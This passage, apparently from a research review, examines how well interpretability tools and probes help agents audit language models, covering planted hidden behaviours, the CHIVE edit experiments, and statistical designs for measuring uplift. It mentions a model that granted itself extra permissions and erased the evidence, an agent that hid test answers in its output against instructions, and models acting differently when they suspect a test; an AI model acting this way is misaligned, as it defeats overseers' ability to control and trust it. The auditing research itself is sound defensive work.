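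Other choices had larger effects. The most realistic method put the behaviour into the preference data from one stage of the model's original training, so that the model learned it alongside everything else. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41.1% over all the training methods. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the answers of models that already had a behaviour. The average was 16.3% for students of trained models and 5.6% for students of preference-trained models, possibly because students learn from ordinary-looking answers and never see the odd texts used to train their teachers.

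The source of the training data also mattered. Among models with equally strong submarine behaviour, those trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on existing data. Shuffling the order of the training examples made little difference, at least for the cake models, so chance doesn't explain the variation between models.

These are static evaluations, in which a language model read the tool's output and guessed the behaviour. They are still relevant to uplift, because a similar language model found almost nothing in most of the models' ordinary answers. The best results also required comparison with the original model, and an auditor of a real system often has no suitable original.

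*How to train your model organism* offers a partial explanation for the spread. The researchers reran the activation-oracle and logit-lens tests on 19 of the same models and got broadly similar results. The logit lens, applied to a model's own activations, revealed more about the behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Activation oracles showed no such pattern. The researchers also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Planting a behaviour can therefore make a tool look worse, and not only better, than it would on an undamaged model.

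These links are only correlations, and one of them was misleading. Among the original Pando models, agents found the rules of the more capable models more easily. But this was equally true of the agent that had no tool and saw only ten decisions, even though the model's general abilities could not have affected those decisions. Simple rules were easier to guess and also damaged the models less in training. The link disappeared once the researchers controlled for rule complexity.

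A result from one set of planted behaviours may therefore not carry over even to the same behaviours planted differently. This doesn't show which set, if any, resembles natural behaviour, and the only direct way to find out is to test tools on behaviours that nobody planted.

### Finding natural behaviours by editing prompts

*Would this change your answer?* describes such a test. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts, then searches for the cause by changing the prompt and measuring the effect.

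For the main test, the researchers ran Gemma 3 27B on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could settle from a single answer. An investigator agent then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new answers and had the other model apply the same question to each answer. A judge scored how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation. Each investigation cost about $2.

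One prompt contained an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

Other edits ruled out rival explanations. With the parameters named "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time. Showing the function without the rest of the script left the rate at 93%, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters do lowered it only to 73%. Gemma evidently relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

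The investigator's explanations may be partly wrong, so the researchers used only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. From each investigation they took up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They discarded claims that fell in between, because chance could easily decide the label.

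The false claims are hard to dismiss because each one tests an idea that the investigator found plausible. The researchers withheld the results from the model that described the edits, so that its descriptions would not give away the answer. They then removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 true and 612 false.

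### Predictions with and without the tools

A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about the activations there. With a natural-language autoencoder, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a description for each. The sparse autoencoder worked the same way but returned the 15 most active features for each token. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUROC of the predictions.

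| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor. Across Opus settings that allowed 2 to 10 calls and 16 to 64 tokens per call, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. On short transcripts, giving Opus the autoencoder's description of every token did not help either.

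The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. It was also the same on all 4,433 claims about Gemma, before the researchers removed any, so their choice of claims does not explain the result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with both autoencoders. The other two predictors' performance barely dropped with the same tools, so most of Gemini's drop must come from how it chose tokens or used the results.

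### Why the evidence did not help

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Tool outputs reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus's yes-or-no judgements, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Some of the changes were improvements. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that reminding Gemma that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't. Opus lowered its probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25. This was closer to the truth, since the reminder made little difference.

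In another case, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would not matter. It lowered its probability for the claim that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32, although that claim was true.

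The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The published percentages imply that about 70 judgements changed from wrong to right and about 100 from right to wrong. More than four fifths of the changes were towards the answer "this edit will have no effect".

The researchers trace the problem to outputs that hardly ever connected the behaviour to the part of the prompt that the edit would change. The outputs nearly always mentioned both, but an agent can already see both in the transcript. A judge examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three (0.6%). Checking every token of the transcripts, including those the agent hadn't chosen, raised this to just 1.2%.

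When a tool hardly ever reports a cause, its failure to report one is almost no evidence against a claim. If it names the cause for only 0.6% of true claims, then by Bayes' rule its failure to name one should reduce the odds that a claim is true by at most 0.6%. Opus sometimes treated such a failure as much stronger evidence. In one example, the autoencoder's description of the decisive word in a prompt was bland, and Opus took this as a sign that the word did not matter. The drift towards "no effect" suggests that Opus often reasoned this way, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

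Vaguer hints were more common, but they usually repeated what was already in the transcript. A judge found at least one supporting hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, the frequency of hints predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding it to Opus's prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001. This is a nearly direct measurement of how much information the hints add, although the judge may have missed subtler evidence.

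### Is it the behaviour or the question?

The researchers contrast this failure with auditing games, where the same kinds of tools had helped. They argue that planted behaviours show up as something out of place. For example, to find a model's secret word, an agent can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, so nothing looks out of place.

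This is plausible, but the two kinds of test also differ in other ways. In an auditing game, the agent has to find a model's hidden behaviour, whereas in CHIVE it already knows the behaviour and has to determine whether a given edit would change it. The agent in CHIVE, Opus 4.8, is also much stronger than the investigator in AuditBench. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because the average benefit of white-box tools in AuditBench was small.

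A later study suggests that the kind of question is a large part of the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read the autoencoder's description of the activation at the square and decided whether Qwen would have answered differently without the square. Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder in several ways, including by giving it access to more layers of the model, but the judge did no better. Training beyond the first fifth of the run didn't help either.

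The experimenters had planted the cause in the prompt here, and the tool's results still did not improve. The same changes to the tool did help with other questions, such as the period when a book was written. One explanation Bazzani and Mossing consider is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Another is that the autoencoder's training does not reward it for describing such information.

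*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) develops the second idea. Training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from others, not for being true. In the paper's tests, descriptions picked out their own activations perfectly, but a predictor given such a description could still fail to separate its true claims from its false ones.

Bazzani and Mossing also show how much uplift can depend on the agent. Qwen3-8B judged a writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text, which leaves less room for the descriptions to improve its accuracy.

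CHIVE did not include a linear probe. We expect one would help little with CHIVE's claims, because a probe's score, like these tools' outputs, doesn't identify a cause. Deception probes are usually used to detect whether a model is being deceptive now, and CHIVE provides no evidence about that use. It does give agents reason to be careful about what they conclude from a score. A high score after a model has deleted some files may show that the model represents deception, but not that it deleted them in order to deceive.

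### A question that an experiment could answer

Anyone who can run the target model could test CHIVE's claims by making the edits, without needing a prediction. The researchers accept this, but reply that any test of explanations needs known answers, and that the tools matter most when the answers are unknown. For example, Anthropic uses the tools in its models' safety reports to investigate whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. CHIVE is a stand-in for such cases, with questions of a similar form. If a tool fails on simple, checkable causes, we have less reason to trust it on obscure ones.

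It is unclear how good a stand-in the test is. Every true claim concerns a behaviour that depends on some editable feature of the prompt, and a careful reader can often spot such a feature. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the paper, one of the researchers calls the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools. But the researcher expects tools to help most where studying a model's inputs and outputs is hardest. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it has recognised a test, and it is very difficult to write a scenario that offers an opportunity for serious harm without looking like a test. A model might also give an answer that it knows is subtly wrong, on a matter where no person could find the error.

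The comment also gives an example in which a tool could have helped with CHIVE's own questions. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and in its written reasoning it gave the show's fame as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A tool that reported the model's attention to list position would have revealed the real cause.

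A reader of the forum post suggested why this might rarely happen. Many of the behaviours could be habits learned from correlations in the training data, for instance if lists of shows tend to begin with the best one. Following such a habit may involve little processing for a tool to detect. If so, the tools might do better on behaviour that involves planning, such as writing code to fool a grader. The researchers also consider this possible.

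### The ban on interventions

The researchers let the predictors read the target model's activations but not change them. This rules out steering, and also activation patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A critic could object that these methods are best suited to the test because they are natural ways to study causes. The researchers reply that the correct answer is itself the result of an intervention, so a predictor that could edit the prompt could run that intervention and see the answer, and one that could edit the activations could come close to doing the same.

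The reply justifies the rule, but the rule limits the result to tools that read activations. Methods that trace how one part of the computation affects another might show the missing connection between cause and behaviour. Gradient attribution, one of the few tools that helped in Pando, measures sensitivity to the input, which is much closer to what CHIVE's claims are about, but the researchers did not test it.

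The rule also leaves the best possible score unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit. If a reader of the transcript had already reached that limit, no tool could have shown any uplift. One result suggests there was at least a little room for improvement. Two Qwen models, trained on tens of thousands of CHIVE's claims about their own behaviour, beat Opus's transcript-only AUROC by 0.015 and 0.033 on the full, unfiltered set of claims, but only matched it on the filtered claims.

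The gain probably did not come from the models having special access to their own internal states. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model was trained on claims about the other, and it then predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own after the same training. For this kind of question, data on how a model has responded to past edits may help an agent more than readings of that model's activations.

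### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

Another defence of the tools is that they help auditors find hypotheses to test by other means, so it matters little if many of the hypotheses are wrong. CHIVE would not measure this benefit, because it gives the predictor a hypothesis and the predictor only has to judge whether it is right.

The researchers assessed this defence by looking at the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used natural-language autoencoders to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the responses in the original language. In another, a model ignored a wrong result from a calculator because it had already worked out the answer itself.

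The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models' training data ended before the cases were published. In 80 attempts, the published cause was the first guess 57 times and among the first three 74 times. The worst result was Opus 4.5's on the Russian answer, with the cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts.

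If an agent can already list the right explanation among a few candidates, it mainly needs help choosing between them, which is what CHIVE tests. The researchers expect this to be the usual case. They think a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get an approximately right explanation of an unexpected behaviour.

The check is suggestive, but it covers only four cases. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have made the important details more prominent. The exercise also begins with a behaviour that someone has already noticed. An agent that doesn't yet know what to look for, such as the AuditBench investigator that discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation from autoencoder features, is in a different position. The researchers accept that tools can generate useful hypotheses about planted behaviours and help scan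 large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual.

### Claims about what a model believed

In their blog post on *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers also concede that detecting a state such as concealment can be valuable even when the tool can't show what the state caused. Bazzani and Mossing describe one such case, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more permissions and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

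However, a claim about what a model believes often implies a prediction about what it would have done had it believed otherwise. One of Anthropic's safety reports concluded that a model had believed its way around a permission check was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, and CHIVE's results suggest that tools of this kind provide little evidence for that. Readings taken after the act are also hard to interpret, because a model can represent its past deception without having intended it beforehand. The CHIVE researchers therefore regard causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like theirs.

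They would prefer to check such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but it is often hard to change only the suspected cause. An easier check is to have someone read the transcript without the tool. Most case studies in the safety reports lack this comparison, so readers can't tell how much of a conclusion came from the tool and how much was already clear from the transcript.

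## Experimental designs that separate the tool's information from the agent's use of it

Comparing an agent's results with and without a tool measures the uplift but doesn't explain it. When the uplift is small, the tool may provide no information about the answer, it may repeat what the agent already knows, or the agent may use it badly. Experimenters can tell these causes apart by running the same cases under further conditions.

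### Nine conditions on the same cases

The table lists nine conditions, what to compare each with, and which of Pando, AuditBench and CHIVE included it.

| Condition | Compare with | What the difference measures | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool scored alone | Guessing | Intrinsic accuracy | All three |
| Agent without the tool, on an equal budget | Guessing | What the agent achieves from its other evidence | All three |
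| Agent free to call the tool | Agent without the tool | Uplift in ordinary use | AuditBench, CHIVE |
| Output placed in the agent's context | Agent free to call the tool | Loss from not calling the tool, or calling it badly | Pando, part of CHIVE |
| Output with a statement of its reliability | Output without the statement | Loss from not knowing how far to trust the tool | None |
| Shuffled outputs in the same format | Genuine outputs | How much the agent's decisions depend on the content | None |
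| Correct answer in the same format | Genuine outputs | What the agent would gain from a perfect tool of this form | None |
| Statistical model combining the agent's unaided probability with the tool's score | The same model without the score | What the tool adds to the agent's own judgement | CHIVE, for one tool |
| Fixed rule acting on the tool alone | Agent with the output | Whether the agent's judgement improves on the tool | None |

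In Pando, Zhong and colleagues put every tool's output straight into the agent's context, so the agent couldn't skip a tool. In AuditBench, most tools were optional, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to examine the agent's investigations to learn how often it didn't call them. CHIVE comes closest to a full set of these designs. On short transcripts, *Would this change your answer?* also gave the predictor all the autoencoder's descriptions at once, and it ran a combining test on the frequency of supporting hints.

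All three benchmarks scored tools alone, but those scores cannot replace results from the other conditions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a signal with a better benchmark score is worth more by itself but may not add more to what the user already knows.

Letting the agent call a tool freely can also help, because the agent may choose better inputs than the experimenter would. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on six published studies of how parts of small language models work together. One, built on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls for each part it studied. The other read a fixed set of results once. The two systems' explanations matched the published ones about equally well.

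### Shuffled outputs and correct answers

An experimenter can shuffle a probe's outputs by giving each case the score of another case chosen at random. Alarms stay equally common but carry no information about the case. If the agent does as well with shuffled scores as with genuine ones, any improvement came from something other than the scores' information, such as a prompt that made the agent look again. Yoo used a control of this kind, substituting readings from other passages.

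Shuffled text is easier to spot than a shuffled number, because it may mention a subject that the transcript doesn't. Experimenters can also shuffle only among cases that the agent gave similar probabilities without the tool. This removes only the information that the scores would have added to the agent's judgement, while preserving the information they share with it.

Haklay and colleagues shuffled by degrees. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly permuted copy of itself:

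noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × permuted

Accuracy hardly changed until the noise level α passed 0.7 and then fell substantially, so the systems were relying on the results. The stability at lower noise is harder to interpret, because the systems may have recovered the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

The opposite control gives the agent the correct answer in the tool's usual format. For a probe, every bad output gets a high score and every good one a low score. For a tool that returns text, the experimenter writes a description that states the answer in the tool's style. This control would have been useful in CHIVE, where the autoencoder almost never named the cause of a behaviour, so we don't know whether the predictor would have used a description that did.

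### Two agents with the same uplift

In the approve-or-hold example, two agents could achieve the same uplift for different reasons. One calls the probe on a random 58% of outputs and uses the result perfectly, holding an output if either its own reading or the probe flags it. The other always calls the probe and follows its result. The table gives the average loss per output.

| Condition | Calls the probe 58% of the time | Always follows the probe |
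|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Free to call the probe | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Score in the context | 0.1505 | 0.19 |
| Shuffled scores in the context | 0.363 | 0.982 |
| Correct answers in the context | 0.045 | 0 |
| Combining model | 0.1505 | 0.1505 |
| Fixed rule on the probe alone | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When free to call the probe, both agents gain 0.055 of an available 0.0945, or 58%. Putting the probe's score in the context solves the first agent's problem but does not help the second. The second agent exactly matches the fixed rule, which suggests that its own reading of the transcript no longer contributes anything. Its developer would do better to have a program combine the agent's judgement with the probe's score.

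Both agents do worse with shuffled scores than with no probe, because they act on meaningless alarms. The first agent does 0.21 better with genuine scores than with shuffled ones, which is more than twice its improvement over having no probe. Shuffling therefore tests whether an agent uses the scores, but it exaggerates how much they help.

The second agent seems to do better with the correct answers because it follows them blindly, while the first still holds the 450 good outputs that it flags from its own reading. Holding them is a mistake only if the first agent knows the scores are now perfect. If it believes the real probe's error rates still apply, it is right to hold them.

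The percentage of value realised also depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues start from an ideal user with no evidence, whose loss here would be 0.90. From that baseline, the second agent realises 95% of the combined value of the transcript and the probe. Guo and colleagues' framework for measuring reliance starts from the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The equivalent baseline here is a loss of 0.19, and the second agent realises none of the 0.0395 still available. A team deciding whether to add a probe to an existing agent should start from that agent's unaided loss, which gives 58%.

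It takes less work to check how much an agent could gain from the tool before running the agent with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes estimating this in three steps: how much better decisions would be with the best use of all the evidence than with none, how much of that improvement people miss when they decide unaided, and what an explanation changes. In the paper's example of doctors deciding on biopsies, the first step gave a possible improvement of about 25% over the baseline, so an explanation could help.

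### Choosing the outcome measure

Pando's main measure is the share of correct predictions, AuditBench's is the share of runs in which one of ten guesses is right, and CHIVE's is the AUROC of the predictor's probabilities. None of them accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. A team with a particular decision in mind should ask the agent for both a probability and an action, and add up the losses from the actions.

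CHIVE shows that AUROC can stay nearly the same while an agent's errors change. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8's AUROC fell by only 0.006, but the model wrongly rejected about 68 more of the 682 true claims and wrongly accepted about 43 fewer of the 612 false ones. This change would help a user if a wrong acceptance did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, and hurt them otherwise. But a user it would help doesn't need the tool, because raising the threshold on the transcript-only probability would also reduce wrong acceptances. The comparison should therefore use the threshold that minimizes the user's expected harm in each condition, chosen on separate cases.

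If the costs are uncertain, the team can report the loss for a range of costs. The squared error of the agent's probabilities is a convenient summary because it is equivalent to averaging the loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1 with equal weight. In an open-ended investigation, scoring only the agent's first guess would be closer to the decision a user has to make than giving credit if any of ten guesses is correct.

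### Fitting the combining model

The combining model estimates how well a simple program could use the agent's judgement and the tool together. For a probe, a suitable form is

log-odds that the output is bad = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)) + c × s

where p is the agent's probability without the probe, s is the probe's score, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to labelled cases. The program then takes the action with the lower expected loss. Guo and colleagues used the same idea to estimate what an AI's predictions could add to people's judgements of deepfake videos.

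The right comparison is with the same model fitted without s. If the agent is overconfident, a and b correct for this, and that improvement does not come from the probe.

The team must fit the model on some cases and test it on others. Adding s can't make the fit worse on the cases used for fitting, so even random scores seem to add information. The problem gets worse as the tool's output gets more detailed. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues warn that the estimate can look perfect with text or images, because nearly every case is unique and the model can memorise the answers. They group similar outputs, learn the best action for each group on one part of the data, and measure performance on the rest. All cases from one target model or scenario should go into the same part, and no case should come from the probe's training data.

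A second fit uses the agent's probability after it has seen the score. If adding the score still improves the predictions, the agent didn't use all of the score's information. If it doesn't, either the agent has already used the information or there was little to use, as *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* points out. The first fit shows which is more likely.

The model sets no upper limit on what an agent can achieve, since an agent may recognise cases in which the probe is unreliable.

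### How many runs are enough

An experiment has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of giving a significant result when the effect is real. To detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent runs. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation. A rise from 35% to 40% takes about 1,470 runs per condition. AuditBench has 896, which would give 59% power if the runs were independent.

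They are not independent, because each target model accounts for 16 of them. Another run on a model whose behaviour the agent nearly always finds adds little information. If two runs on the same model have correlation ρ, then m models with k runs each are worth

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For AuditBench this is 896 if ρ is 0 and only 56 if ρ is 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which corresponds to a ρ of one third. On that assumption, AuditBench's 896 runs are worth about 149 independent ones, and even unlimited runs on the same 56 models would be worth only 168.

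Ignoring such grouping can make results look much more precise than they are. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On another, it was only 1.10 times the naive one, so experimenters have to measure the effect in their own data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

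Reducing the randomness of the agent's answers is not a good remedy. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a case may then always succeed, and one that succeeds 40% of the time may always fail. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between cases, and running the agent more times on each case does not reduce that variance.

### Pairing and resampling by target model

Running both conditions on the same target models helps a great deal, because differences in difficulty cancel out. For each model i, let dᵢ be the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it. The uplift is the average of these differences, d̄, and its standard error is

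√( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Suppose again that success rates are evenly spread, with 56 models and 16 runs per condition. If an experimenter treats the two conditions as unrelated, the standard error of the uplift is 5.8 percentage points. If the experimenter pairs the results by model, and the tool helps every model by about the same amount, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the power to detect a five-point uplift is 74%.

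Tools rarely help every model equally. In AuditBench, Petri's transcripts raised the success rate by 38 points for one behaviour and lowered it by 36 for another. If the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 3.3 points and the power drops to 33%. Reaching 80% power would then take about 190 models with 16 runs each, or about 126 with unlimited runs. Adding target models therefore helps more than adding runs, at least if the aim is to predict the tool's effect on new models. An experimenter who cares only about these 56 models can ignore the variation between them.

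Pairing can also change how we read published results. Zhong and colleagues report a separate 90% interval for each tool in Pando. For models without explanations, the intervals for the agent alone (75.0% ± 2.3) and with gradient attribution (77.9% ± 2.2) overlap, but they don't account for both conditions using the same 240 models. In both conditions, the agent did far better on shallow trees than on deep ones. This difference by depth alone implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two sets of scores. With this correlation, the 2.9-point gain is just over twice its standard error and significant at the 5% level.

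Resampling gives a confidence interval without a formula. The experimenter draws 56 target models at random from the 56, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn model under both conditions, and computes the difference between conditions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. The group to resample may be larger than a single model. Four AuditBench models share each behaviour, so resampling the 14 behaviours would be safer, although 14 groups are too few for a very reliable interval. In CHIVE, up to four claims come from one investigation, so the investigation is the natural group.

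For more than two conditions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model, which fits an average for each condition and a random offset for each group of related questions. The model assumes that results within every group are equally correlated, which experimenters should check. Testing many tools also makes false positives more likely. With 12 useless tools and independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one looks significant. *evalci* can apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 12 p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on.

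A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a tool is useless. Experimenters should decide beforehand on the smallest uplift worth having, and conclude that the tool helps too little only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift lies below that value.

### Agents that know or guess the answer

An agent can succeed without using its evidence if it has already memorized the answer. One of the studies that Haklay and colleagues used explains how GPT-2 predicts the recipient in a sentence such as "John gave a drink to". When they asked Claude Opus 4.1 about this mechanism, it listed specific components and their functions from memory. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, also recalled the study.

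This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original study, and it still made mistakes. On another task, it showed no sign of remembering the study but guessed a similar mechanism from the task alone. Experimenters can test for both problems by asking the agent for its answer before it sees any results.

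AuditBench is open to the same problem now that its list of behaviours is public. An agent that had memorised the 14 behaviours could name any ten of them as its predictions and succeed on 71% of the models without investigating, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a newer agent should plant new behaviours.

The published answer can also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues checked a component that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word. Over 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading against the old description would have penalized an agent for reasonably rejecting it.

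### Tools tuned to an agent's score

Developers who can't run full agent experiments may tune a tool until a language model does well on questions about its output. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) automated this tuning for statistical models of tabular data, not for tools that read a language model's internals. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the models to predict well and to print a summary that GPT-4o could use to answer questions about their predictions.

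The coding agent worked with 43 tests, and the researchers held out another 157. Some of the agent's models scored well on the 43 tests but much worse on the held-out tests. Their summaries often contained answers to the 43 tests, although the agent's instructions prohibited this. Among the other models, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.65.

When Singh and colleagues gave ten of the best models to four data-analysis agents, the agents' average scores on a separate benchmark still rose by 8% to 73%. Tuning to an agent-scored test can therefore produce real improvements, but distinguishing these improvements from recited answers requires held-out tests and a full task.

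A probe's score can't contain a recited answer, but developers can still tune the wording of the message that reports it. A developer who tries 20 wordings and reports the best result on the same cases will overstate the uplift. AuditBench has a mild form of this problem because its developers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 target models. The other 44 models give a cleaner comparison.

### Unequal effort and a single agent

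A tool can also appear to help because the agents given it also got a better prompt. Singh and colleagues checked for this by using the same wording to recommend two existing software packages instead of their own. For two agents built on GitHub Copilot, these prompts changed the average score by between −2.4% and +3.4%, while the new models raised it by 73% and 47%. For Codex, the strongest agent, the prompts raised the score by 2.7% and 2.8%, while the new models raised it by 7.9%. About a third of Codex's gain may therefore have come from the prompt.

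Pando gave every agent the same prompts, whereas CHIVE ran an overnight search for better prompts only for the tools. This search favoured the tools, so it makes their failure more convincing, but if they had succeeded, the baseline would have needed the same search for a fair comparison. Budgets can also bias a comparison. AuditBench's token limit let agents with tools read much more than the agent without them.

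Results from one agent may not apply to another. Codex gained the least from the new statistical models, and in CHIVE only Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the autoencoders. AuditBench's uplift figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, so they don't show which tools would help a stronger investigator.

### A minimal protocol for one probe and one agent

A team with one probe and one agent doesn't need all nine conditions. The following steps cover the main causes of failure.

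1. Write down the possible actions, the loss from each kind of error and the smallest gain worth having.
2. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training the probe, including good outputs that look suspicious. Divide them into a fitting set and a test set, keeping all cases from one target model or scenario together.
3. Run the agent on every case without the probe, and record its probability and its action. Do this twice on the test set. The two runs should give the same average loss apart from chance, and a larger difference points to a fault in the experiment.
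4. Score the probe on the same cases. On the fitting set, fit the combining model with and without the score, and compare the two on the test set. If the score clearly adds less than the smallest useful gain, improve the probe before testing the agent with it.
5. Run the agent on the test set with the probe's score in its context, along with the detection and false-alarm rates from the fitting set. Start each run afresh, so that the agent doesn't see its earlier verdict. Repeat with shuffled scores and the same prompt.
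6. Compute the paired differences in loss, with intervals from resampling whole target models or scenarios. If the agent does no better with genuine scores than with shuffled ones, it isn't using them. If it does clearly worse than the combining model, let the combining model make the decision.

The test set needs enough bad outputs. In the approve-or-hold example, detecting the full gain of 0.0945 with 80% power takes about 1,650 independent outputs drawn at random, about 165 of them bad. If the team instead tests equal numbers of good and bad outputs and weights the results to reflect a 10% rate of bad outputs, about 380 are enough. Detecting the gain of 0.055 from an agent that only follows the probe would still take about 1,900. A small team can therefore find out with a few hundred outputs whether a good agent benefits from a good probe, but it will often be unable to distinguish a modest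 benefit from none.
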